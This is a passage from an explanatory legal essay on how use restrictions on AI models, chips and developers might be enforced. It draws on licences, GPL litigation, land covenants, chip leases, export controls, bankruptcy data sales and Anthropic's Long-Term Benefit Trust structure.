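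In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several models made by training other companies' models on the output of its own R1. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta's licence required the name of any such model to begin with "Llama", so the name breached the licence unless Meta had privately agreed to it. DeepSeek also put the release under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence with no use restrictions, while noting that the underlying model had come under Meta's. Although the naming breach was visible to anyone, Meta does not appear to have taken any public action. Compliance with the licence's bans on harmful uses is far harder to check.

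### What free software has achieved

Free-software licences have a much better record. The most important is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux and many other programs. Anyone may copy, change and sell GPL software, but whoever distributes it must provide the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. Programmers call this approach copyleft because it uses copyright to keep software open.

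The GPL's enforcers usually settle. Advocacy groups often reach a resolution with the company before anyone sues, as National Law Review noted in 2021. Some lawsuits have succeeded. In 2010, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York charity that supports free-software projects, and a programmer who owned copyright in the BusyBox tool won an injunction and $90,000 in damages from the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics, which had stopped defending the case.

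According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), until recently only copyright holders had brought American lawsuits over version 2 of the GPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy is now testing whether an ordinary customer can enforce it. The Conservancy bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018, found GPL software inside and asked for the source code. Vizio made six failed submissions of code, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* (2026). In October 2021 the Conservancy sued as a third-party beneficiary of the contract between Vizio and the programmers. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021) presents the GPL as an ordinary bargain in which a company gets the software in exchange for its promises. The Conservancy seeks only specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, and no money.

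Vizio first argued that the GPL is only a matter of copyright, which would have put the case in federal court. A federal judge disagreed in May 2022 and sent the case back to California's courts, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022) reports. The judge's reason was that the promise to supply source code was an extra element that copyright law doesn't contain. In December 2023 the state court also rejected the argument that copyright law pre-empts the claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). These rulings lend support to enforcing other licences that require people to do something, but less to enforcing a clause that merely forbids copying.

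FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled on December 4, 2025 that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code. On December 23, Leal ruled that version 2 does not oblige Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software or to keep the TV working if they do. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed that a modified TV must keep working. In February 2026, Leal left the main question for a jury because the parties disputed facts about what the licence was meant to do.

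Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) describes the two arguments the jury would hear. The Conservancy says that anyone who buys a product containing GPL software may demand the source code. It also says that Vizio offered it the code directly through a menu on the TV, and that a Conservancy employee accepted the offer by contacting customer support. If the Conservancy won only on the second argument, the case would not settle whether recipients can enforce the GPL itself.

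PPC Land gives the trial date as August 10, 2026, while the Conservancy's case page gives only "late 2026". No verdict appears to have been published by early December. Even a complete victory for the Conservancy in a trial court would not bind other judges, and Villa (2024), in *Vizio lawsuit part 2*, warns that it could be a "Pyrrhic victory" for the GPL. Companies may avoid software that gives every customer a right to sue.

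A win for the Conservancy would be of limited help to the foundation. The GPL gives rights to people who receive the software, so the person with a grievance already has a connection to the licence. The victim of a fake sexual image has usually not downloaded the model, so a behavioural-use licence would have to give victims rights expressly, for instance by letting anyone depicted in a forbidden image enforce the ban. The Conservancy could also detect the breach by buying a television and asking for the code, whereas a weapons designer would be unlikely to answer a similar request.

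Free-software advocates insist on the freedom to run a program for any purpose, so some would not welcome such clauses. The GPL family of licences is designed to resist added limits. Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) defends a provision in one of these licences that lets users remove "further restrictions" added by a distributor.

### Whether courts should enforce the terms

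Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these terms to fail. Companies that trained on other people's work now use these terms to stop others from learning from theirs, which gives them something close to copyright without its limits. The terms can also deter researchers. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned in its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money" from users whose copyright infringement cost it anything. It removed the sentence after complaints from researchers who were studying whether image models reproduce copyrighted pictures.

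Void terms can still deter people who don't know they are void, according to earlier research cited in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026). Newman and Sawicki found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied, and suggest penalties for companies that overuse one-sided ones. They focus mainly on clauses that cut users' rights to sue or claim damages. A ban on training rival models could do similar harm, since a small start-up that can't afford to find out whether the ban is valid may obey it.

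Some deterrence from licence terms is still welcome. A company's lawyers may stop a product because the licence forbids it, and a hosting site can cite the licence when it takes down a model that people use to make abusive images. Henderson and Lemley admit that without these terms developers would have even fewer tools against misuse, but they would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. Such bans would also bind people who never agreed to a licence, and elected lawmakers would choose them. However, a legislature may take years to ban a use that a licence can forbid on the day of release.

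California's AI Transparency Act combines licence terms with statutory duties. It requires certain AI companies to put hidden labels in the content their systems generate and to make licensees preserve the systems' ability to do so. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it should apply whether or not anyone owns the weights.

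That seems a better model for the foundation's weapons condition than a licence alone, partly because the licensor can't waive a statute. Newman and Sawicki found that the great majority of the terms they studied let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. Licences on published weights are harder to change for copies already in circulation, but a developer can write different terms for the next version. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. A year later Meta dropped the ban for Llama 3.1 without needing anyone's consent.

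## Covenants that bind later owners

A ban in a model licence reaches the next user only if each distributor passes it on, but a restriction on a plot of land can bind a later buyer who never agreed to it. Lawyers call such a restriction a servitude, and a covenant that binds later owners is one kind. The foundation in the 20,000-chip example wants its three conditions to work the same way, so that they bind whoever owns the chips in ten years.

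### How promises came to follow land

By the sixteenth century, English courts accepted that a promise in a lease could bind someone who took over the lease. They were much less willing to let a promise bind someone who bought land outright. In *Keppell v Bailey* (1834), the shareholders of a Welsh railway tried to hold the new owners of an ironworks to the old owners' promise to buy all their limestone from one quarry and carry it on that railway. Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, refused, and warned against letting owners attach new kinds of burden to land at their "fancy or caprice".

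The worry about binding later owners was partly practical. Buyers can see a fence or a footpath but not a promise, and land burdened by several generations of promises might become impossible to sell. Former owners would also keep control of land long after they had lost interest in it or died.

Fourteen years later, *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) changed the law. Charles Tulk had sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it as an open garden. The land eventually reached Moxhay, who wanted to build on it. His deed did not mention the promise, but he had known about it when he bought the land. The court stopped him, reasoning that otherwise a buyer could get land cheaply by accepting a restriction and resell it the next day at the full price.

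Judges soon limited the rule to promises not to do something, and only when the holder of the promise owned nearby land that benefited. In 1914 the London County Council lost a case against a builder's wife who had built on plots that her husband had promised to leave clear, because the council owned no neighbouring land. American courts came to have similar doubts about restrictions held "in gross", meaning by someone with no land that benefits. The patients' charity would be that kind of holder, since it has no property next to the chips and only wants the developer to keep its promise.

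### Conservation easements

American conservationists had the same difficulty in the twentieth century. They wanted to keep farms and forests permanently free of buildings, and the natural holder of such a restriction was a charity that owned no neighbouring land. They persuaded legislatures to change the law, and nearly every US state now has a statute allowing conservation easements, which are recorded restrictions on land for purposes such as protecting habitat, farmland or historic buildings. Many of these statutes follow the Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a model law that a national commission of lawyers drafted in 1981.

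Under the model act, an easement is valid despite the common law's objections that the holder owns no land nearby, that courts have never recognised that type of restriction, or that the present owner and the holder have never dealt with each other. But only government bodies and charities with a conservation purpose can be holders. The parties may also give a "third-party right of enforcement" to another body that would have qualified as a holder. A small land trust (a charity that protects land) can therefore hold the easement while a state agency has the right to sue if the trust does nothing.

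Landowners can claim a federal income tax deduction for donating an easement, but only if it is perpetual. The land trust records the easement in the county's land records, where a buyer's lawyer should find it, and prepares a baseline report with maps and photographs of the land's condition at the start. The standards of the national association of land trusts call for an inspection at least once a year after that.

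The National Conservation Easement Database, which is incomplete, lists roughly 200,000 conservation easements covering more than 30 million acres, about the area of Pennsylvania. In a 1999 survey by their national association, land trusts reported about 500 violations on some 7,400 easements, and considered most of them minor. That is about seven violations per hundred easements, counting only those that somebody noticed. Land trusts tend to have more trouble with later owners than with the people who donated the easements, so an annual visit is also a chance to explain the restriction to a new owner. Since 2013 hundreds of trusts have shared the cost of lawsuits through Terrafirma, an insurer they own, which makes it easier for a small charity to face a wealthy landowner in court.

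A holder can still lose the right to enforce an easement. If it buys the land, the easement may end under the doctrine of merger, since nobody can hold a restriction against themselves, and the next buyer may then take the land free of it. If the holder knows about a breach and waits years to sue, the legal deadline may pass, or a court may reject the claim because the delay was unfair to the owner.

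Courts have also traditionally read unclear restrictions in favour of the owner, a rule known as strict construction. Wetlands America Trust, a conservation charity, held an easement on a farm in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the owner put up a building of nearly 35,000 square feet for a creamery, a bakery and wine tasting. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Virginia applied strict construction and ruled that the easement allowed the building. A court could read the foundation's ban on "any use in weapons" just as narrowly, and might let the developer sell targeting software for missiles that someone else builds.

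The holder may also agree to end the restriction. A county in Wyoming held an easement on a ranch and agreed to end it after new owners asked. A resident named Hicks sued, but the state's supreme court held that he had no standing to challenge the termination, according to Land Trust Alliance's *Hicks v. Dowd* (2018). Neighbours in Maryland also lost in the trial court when they tried to stop a dairy from building a creamery on farmland under an easement. On appeal, they argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, that the creamery had harmed them, and that the easement was a charitable trust in which they had an interest, according to an opinion published by Maryland Courts. Conservation statutes provide an official holder to enforce a restriction when no neighbour can, but other people may have no more rights than before.

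### Parkland that became a data centre

A dispute in Taylor, Texas, involves a land restriction that had no working holder. In 1999 a local family transferred about 87 acres to a charity, the Texas Parks and Recreation Foundation, for a nominal $10. Newsweek's *Texas Family Gave 87 Acres for a Park in 1999* quotes the deed, under which the land was "to be held in trust for future use as parkland by Williamson County, Texas". In 2003 the charity transferred the land to another park charity, which transferred it to the city of Taylor later that year. Neither 2003 deed repeated the parkland wording.

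In 2008 the city transferred the land to its economic development corporation in exchange for 39 acres and $15,000. In April 2025 the corporation sold about 52 acres of it for $10 million to a company building a data centre for Blueprint Data Centers. A city official told Newsweek that none of the staff involved in the sale had known of the family's intentions.

Pamela Griffin, who lives nearby, had as a child heard the landowner promise her father a park. She and a few other residents looked up the deed. Griffin, three of her siblings and another neighbour then sued, paying the lawyer with money the siblings had inherited from their parents, according to Texas Public Radio's *It was supposed to be a park*. A judge temporarily blocked the work.

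The block ended on October 8, 2025, when Judge Ryan Larson refused an injunction and dismissed the case, ruling that the neighbours had no standing. They had argued that owning adjoining land gave them a stake in how others used the site. According to Taylor Press' *Judge rules in favor of data center*, Blueprint's lawyers answered that the neighbours' land touches only a strip 500 to 600 feet wide that the development corporation had kept. Because of the strip, no home bordered the site.

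The ruling on standing left open whether the 1999 words still bind anyone. The city says the line was a note about the family's intent and "was not a deed restriction". According to Taylor Press's account of the testimony, the line is at the top of the deed, and that position may help the city's case. The line's absence from the later deeds should matter less, because a recorded deed normally puts later buyers on notice of what it contains, and Moxhay's deed had left out the Leicester Square promise too. The neighbours can also point to the phrase "held in trust". In another American case, a court found that a 1975 deed had created a perpetual charitable trust, according to Land Trust Alliance's *Parker v. Dungan* (2018).

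Even if the Taylor deed did create a trust, the neighbours might not be able to enforce it. Land Trust Alliance's *Three Bills, Inc. v. City of Parma* (2018) summarises a case in which residents tried to enforce deed restrictions against the city of Parma, Ohio. An appeals court held that neither a gift of land to the public, nor a charitable trust, nor ownership of adjoining land gave them standing. Texas law on parks probably offers little help either. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Code's *Protection of Public Parks and Recreational Lands* requires a city to look for a "feasible and prudent alternative" before it approves a project on public land, but only if the land was "designated and used" as a park. FOX 7 Austin's *Taylor residents fight sale of property to tech developer* reports that Taylor never turned this land into one.

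The neighbours have appealed to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Griffin v. NCP Travis TPP Project, LLC* (2025). The data centre company asked the court to extend the deadline for its brief to January 26, 2026. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

On September 17, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said he was investigating whether anyone had "modified, released or terminated" the restriction and might go to court to uphold it, according to KUT News' *Paxton says his office is investigating proposed data center on deeded parkland* (2026). Residents told Austin Free Press' *Misdeeds?* (2026) that the investigation would matter little unless Paxton quickly obtained an injunction to pause construction. They are probably right, since judges are reluctant to order the demolition of a finished building, and this building is part of a $1 billion project.

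Keller, a city in North Texas, got better protection by bargaining before construction began. In the autumn of 2026 it settled a dispute over a data centre planned in neighbouring Westlake. CBS News' *Westlake approves agreement, clearing way for controversial North Texas data center* reports that Keller gained contractual rights to enforce limits on noise and operations at the site. The settlement provides for an independent study of existing noise and quarterly monitoring for three years after the data centre opens. Keller is a named holder with a right to sue and a way to gather facts, all of which the Griffins lacked. Its lawyers will still want those terms in the land records, because a contract alone may not bind the next owner.

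### Why chips do not carry restrictions

Chips lack most of what makes a land restriction workable. Land stays in one place and the county keeps a public record of its owners, whereas a GPU is easy to carry across a border, and there is no general public register where a second-hand buyer could look up its serial number and find any promises made about it. For cheap goods, checking would often cost more than the goods themselves.

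Courts have mostly refused to enforce restrictions on goods against later owners. In 1904 an English judge ruled that a tobacco company could not enforce a minimum price against a retailer by printing the condition on the packets. Ships have come closest to an exception. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, enforced a charter against a ship's new owner, who had known about the charter when buying the ship. An English judge declined to follow that decision in 1958.

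In the leading American case, Lexmark sold some of its printer toner cartridges at a discount of about 20% to customers who promised to use them only once and not to pass the empties to anyone but Lexmark. It fitted these cartridges with a microchip to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empties, bypassed the microchip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. Lexmark sued several of these companies, including Impression Products, for patent infringement.

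In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells the item, whatever restrictions it tries to attach. All eight participating justices agreed about sales within the United States, and seven agreed about sales abroad. Chief Justice John Roberts traced the law's dislike of restraints on resale to the English jurist Edward Coke in 1628. Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which could hardly do business if the maker of every part could sue over how the shop used it.

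The court left open the possibility that Lexmark had a contract claim against its own customers, but suing them would have been unattractive and would not have given Lexmark a remedy against Impression Products. Nvidia would face the same obstacle if it sold a chip with a cap on training runs and tried to use its patents against a later owner.

A manufacturer can restrict the use of software more easily than the use of chips it has sold, because it usually licenses software and keeps ownership. Since 2017 Nvidia's licence for the drivers that run its consumer GPUs has forbidden their use in data centres. A similar term could bind a chip's next owner, who would also need the drivers. But Nvidia, which earns money by selling more chips, would hold the right to enforce the term, and it would depend on the same copyright and contract arguments as any other licence term.

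### Leases, security interests and a possible statute

The simplest way around the rule on sold goods is for the foundation to buy the chips and lease them to the developer. The developer would then have no ownership to pass on, and anyone who "bought" the cluster from the developer would normally have to return it to the foundation. Leasing is already common in the industry. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI reportedly arranged for a separate company to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years.

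A 25-year lease could fail, though, because US commercial law treats a lease as a disguised sale if the customer must pay for the whole term and cannot cancel, and the term lasts as long as the goods are useful. AI chips probably lose most of their value in well under ten years, so a court could decide that the developer owned the chips all along and the foundation was merely a lender. Shorter leases in which the chips are actually returned at the end would avoid this. They would also force the two sides to decide whether the next generation of chips should carry the same conditions.

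The foundation could also openly act as a lender. It could lend the developer the price of the cluster, take a security interest in the chips, and forgive part of the loan each year that the developer kept the conditions. After a breach the rest would fall due, and the foundation could seize the chips if the developer didn't pay. A security interest is a lender's claim on property that a borrower puts up as collateral, and the lender can file a public notice of it. In the United States the claim generally survives a sale that the lender did not approve. Chips already serve as collateral for large loans, such as the $2.3 billion that the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed against its Nvidia chips in 2023.

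Someone who buys chips from a dealer in the ordinary course of business may take them free of a lender's claim, provided the dealer granted that claim. The public notice of the claim also lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. More fundamentally, a security interest gives the foundation a claim on the chips but does not oblige the buyer to respect the 10^26 limit. The threat of losing the chips might still be enough to make the buyer agree to the limit.

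A legislature could make recorded restrictions on chips bind later buyers, as the conservation statutes did for land. It would need to choose who may hold a restriction and create a register by serial number. No legislature appears to have done so. The idea is more plausible for a data-centre GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars than for a toner cartridge, and aircraft owners and their lenders already use public registers. But Lord Brougham's objection would apply here too. Chips under different private restrictions would be harder to sell, and a careless funder could tie up useful computing for no good reason.

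### Export controls

The United States already has one set of rules that continues to apply to a chip when its owner changes. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover American goods wherever they are in the world. If a distributor in Singapore bought controlled chips lawfully and wanted to sell them to a company in another country, it might need a US licence for the resale, which the rules call a re-export. A change of user or use within the same foreign country can also require a licence.

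The rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States using certain American technology or equipment. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over drives it had made abroad and sold to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Another provision forbids people to buy, sell, finance or service an item when they know it was exported illegally. It binds people who have no contract with the manufacturer or the US government, which the foundation cannot do by itself.

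Courts accept this because the duty comes from a statute and regulations rather than from a seller's wish to control its customers. The penalties are far heavier than damages for breach of contract. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, much of it to China.

Export controls still make a poor model for the foundation's conditions. They concern where chips go and who uses them there, so a buyer in Texas can train a model of any size without breaking them. They have mostly not covered foreign customers who rent chips over the internet. The bureau also has few people to inspect chips abroad. And the government can drop a restriction when its priorities change, or trade it away, much as Microsoft and OpenAI traded theirs. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia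 could sell H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue.

### What bankruptcy does to promises about data

A company's promises can fail when it goes bankrupt. In a US bankruptcy, the company may reject many of its continuing contracts, leaving the other side with a damages claim that will probably pay only a fraction of the loss. It may also sell its assets "free and clear" of many claims that others had on them. Promises that run with land are more likely to survive. In 2016 a New York bankruptcy judge let Sabine, an oil and gas company, drop its pipeline contracts after concluding that the promises in them did not run with the land under Texas law. If they had, the contracts would have been much harder to drop.

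Personal data has had some protection in bankruptcy sales since the collapse of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information. When Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the Federal Trade Commission sued. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Under a rule Congress added in 2005, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids such a transfer can sell personal information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who examines the likely effect on customers but cannot veto the sale.

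The DNA-testing company 23andMe tested these rules when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy had told customers that their data could change hands in a bankruptcy, so they had arguably agreed to a sale. More than two dozen states objected, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data.

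The drugmaker Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then bid $305 million, and the judge approved its purchase that month. TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policy, to keep letting customers delete their data, and to transfer genetic data in any later sale or bankruptcy only to an American buyer that accepted the same policy. The last promise is a flow-down clause, which the states got because a court had to approve the sale and the publicity was intense. Nothing in the original bargain had provided for it.

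Character.AI, whose users hold long and often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Children therefore seem to have kept a protection that adults did not, even though the objections covered users' chats generally.

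The foundation's patient records might get less protection than either company's data. The 2005 rule covers information that individuals gave the bankrupt company when obtaining a product or service for personal use. The developer's records would come from hospitals, often with names removed, so the rule probably would not apply. Medical privacy law might still block a sale, but only if it covered the developer and the records. The hospitals would be safer keeping the records on their own servers and letting the developer train there, because the developer would then have no records to sell in bankruptcy. This arrangement would not stop the sale of a model trained on the records.

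### Selling the 20,000 chips

Suppose that in the fourth year the developer runs short of money and sells the whole cluster to a defence contractor. If the foundation has only a contract, it can sue the developer, which may have little money left. The contractor owns the chips and can use them for weapons. The foundation might have a claim against the contractor for interfering with the contract, but it would normally have to show that the contractor knew about the conditions and helped cause the breach. Buyers would find it harder to plead ignorance if the foundation wrote to likely ones as soon as a sale looked possible.

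If the foundation had leased the chips, it could demand them back from the contractor. It could also recover them if the developer went bankrupt, though the court might delay this and the developer could try to keep the lease by meeting its terms. With a security interest, the foundation could claim the chips or the money from their sale, but the chips might still end up with someone who never agreed to the weapons ban. A lease is therefore the better way to enforce the ban, provided the foundation can afford to own 20,000 chips and replace them as they age.

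The foundation could also ask the data centre's landowner to record a covenant limiting what happens on the site, since the building and its power connection are hard to move, unlike the chips. Conservation statutes cover only conservation purposes, so the traditional rules would apply, and the foundation would need to own land next door that benefits from the covenant. It could buy a strip like the one that defeated the Griffins. But a limit on the size of an AI model would do little for a neighbouring field, and a court might refuse to let it run with the land for that reason. A cap on electricity use would have a better chance, because it would affect noise and generators. However, it would restrict total computing on the site only roughly, and the owner could still use all of that electricity for one very long training run.

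## Trusts and special shares that control a developer's board

A lease on the chips and a covenant on the building restrict only equipment, so the developer's managers could obey both and still rent computing elsewhere to train a much larger model. To prevent this, the foundation would need some power over the company itself. One way to get it is to have a trust choose the company's directors.

### Trusts without a beneficiary

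A trust separates control of property from the benefit of it. If a grandmother leaves a house to her lawyer in trust for her grandson, the lawyer legally owns the house and decides when to let, repair or sell it, but any rent or sale proceeds belong to the grandson. The grandson is also the obvious person to enforce the trust, because he loses money if the lawyer cheats.

A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiary who can enforce it. For a long time, English courts refused to enforce most such trusts for that reason. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left property to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he thought best. The bishop was willing to carry out the gift, but the judge, Sir William Grant, held it void because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance."

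Charitable trusts have always been the main exception, because a public official can sue on the public's behalf. Judges also tolerated a few small trusts, such as those for looking after a pet or a grave, which the trustees could choose whether to carry out.

Legislatures have since allowed more purpose trusts. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows non-charitable purpose trusts for up to 21 years. The trust document can name a person to enforce the trust, and a court can appoint someone if it names nobody. Delaware has a similar statute without the 21-year limit. Whoever sets up the trust can therefore choose its enforcer, and may well choose someone friendly.

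### From a purpose to power over directors

A company can separate control from the right to profits by issuing different classes of shares. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust, which decides how to run the company. The family gave the other 98% to a non-profit that receives the profits and spends them on protecting the environment.

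A special share is a class of stock that carries control rights and little or no economic value. Some special shares work much like a use restriction, because they list particular acts that need the holder's consent. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share". U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent for acts such as moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary told it that the government would use its share to block the move.

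AI companies that use special shares have mostly preferred a broader power, the right to elect directors. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever elects most of them ultimately decides who runs the company. But this power is not tied to any particular limit. Suppose a trust elects most of a developer's directors, and the chief executive wants to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The trustees could replace the directors with people who would stop the run, or they could decide in good faith that the larger model would be better for humanity and allow it. Anyone challenging that decision would have to prove that the trustees had failed to serve a very broad purpose, which is much harder than proving that a training run exceeded a fixed limit.

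Trustees can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the company was founded, though this differs from holding the company to a promise. That flexibility is very useful in AI, where a list of banned uses from 2019 would already look incomplete.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the best-documented trust of this kind in AI. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. It has five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

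Anthropic's trust holds a special share, called Class T, which gave the trustees the right to elect a few directors at first and a majority within four years. The company said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. It wanted them to concentrate on rare, extreme decisions, for instance by making sure managers had an incentive to test new models carefully instead of rushing them to market.

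Anthropic then went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public, describe five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
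| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

A right to appoint most of a board gives trustees a majority only if they fill the seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user loops, reports that in early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders. If the board had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

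The Class T share does not generally let the trust vote on matters that Anthropic puts to its stockholders. It requires Anthropic only to notify the trust of certain major steps, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a decision, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace them. Some press accounts overstate these powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), for example, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

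The choice of trustees has also changed the character of the trust. The original five included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three who were serving in October 2026: Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That may matter less if the trustees are applying a plain numerical limit, which a non-specialist can understand, than if they have to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

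### The founders' share

The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company, Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without diluting this voting power. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can control it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

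The founders also have votes beyond the Class F share. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares among the seven, including some stock options. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies under which Amodei votes the shares of charitable stockholders.

The founders can outvote everyone else in a general stockholder vote, where the trust has no say, but the trust can elect most of the board.

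This division should eventually shift in the trust's favour. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Libnanews reports that the trust would then keep its right to appoint directors for as long as the Class T share lasts. Class A holders would decide the remaining seats and other general questions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also become staggered, with only some directors up for election each year. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect. The trust may matter most in the second half of a restriction meant to last 25 years.

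### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), co-written by John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, describes the provisions as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees.

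The failsafe does not seem to have been in the company's charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of its shares. loops found that, under the charter in force before the listing, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's agreement, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust's own documents.

After reading the 2026 filing, Zvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing's cover pages fit this reading but do not confirm it, because they give Class F a vote on general matters and Class E a vote on "certain limited matters" without listing them. The reading also fits the 2023 design. A share with 50.1% of the votes would not amount to a supermajority, so the founders would need allies, and employees whose stock carries votes on a few special questions seem well suited to that role. Zvi's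 reading is probably right, but the exact votes depend on the charter and the trust agreement that Anthropic filed alongside the prospectus.

If Zvi is right, the people who can overrule the trust are mostly insiders. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the votes expire when the Class F share does. According to Rijo, employees lose the stock if they go to work for a rival. These terms make the override less useful to investors who want a quick profit. However, an employee who left for a competitor in protest at Anthropic's conduct would lose the vote.

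### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Enforcing the trust can mean making Anthropic respect the trust's rights, for example by seating the directors whom the trustees elect. The trust has standing to do this itself, as a third-party enforcer, because it is a stockholder and Delaware law lets stockholders ask a court to rule on a disputed election.

Critics have claimed that only Anthropic and its stockholders can make the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust do their job. The claim goes back to a 2023 article. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the article's statement that the trust agreement "also authorizes" enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. The critic took this to mean that the company and stockholders, and not the trustees, could enforce the agreement, but admitted not knowing what the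 statement meant.

The word "also" counts against the claim that nobody else can enforce the agreement, because it leaves room for others, such as a person appointed by a court. But the sentence expressly gives a right to sue to the company, which the trust is meant to oversee, and to investors with a large stake in its profits. This is an odd group, and it does not include the public, for whose benefit the trust exists. If the trustees let Anthropic abandon a safety commitment, those with a clear right to sue would include the people who had gained most from that decision.

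Anthropic filed its trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. Before then, outsiders could not check who had the right to enforce it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the trust structure, and new stockholders will be able to read the agreement closely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic has warned stockholders that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

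### OpenAI's board in November 2023

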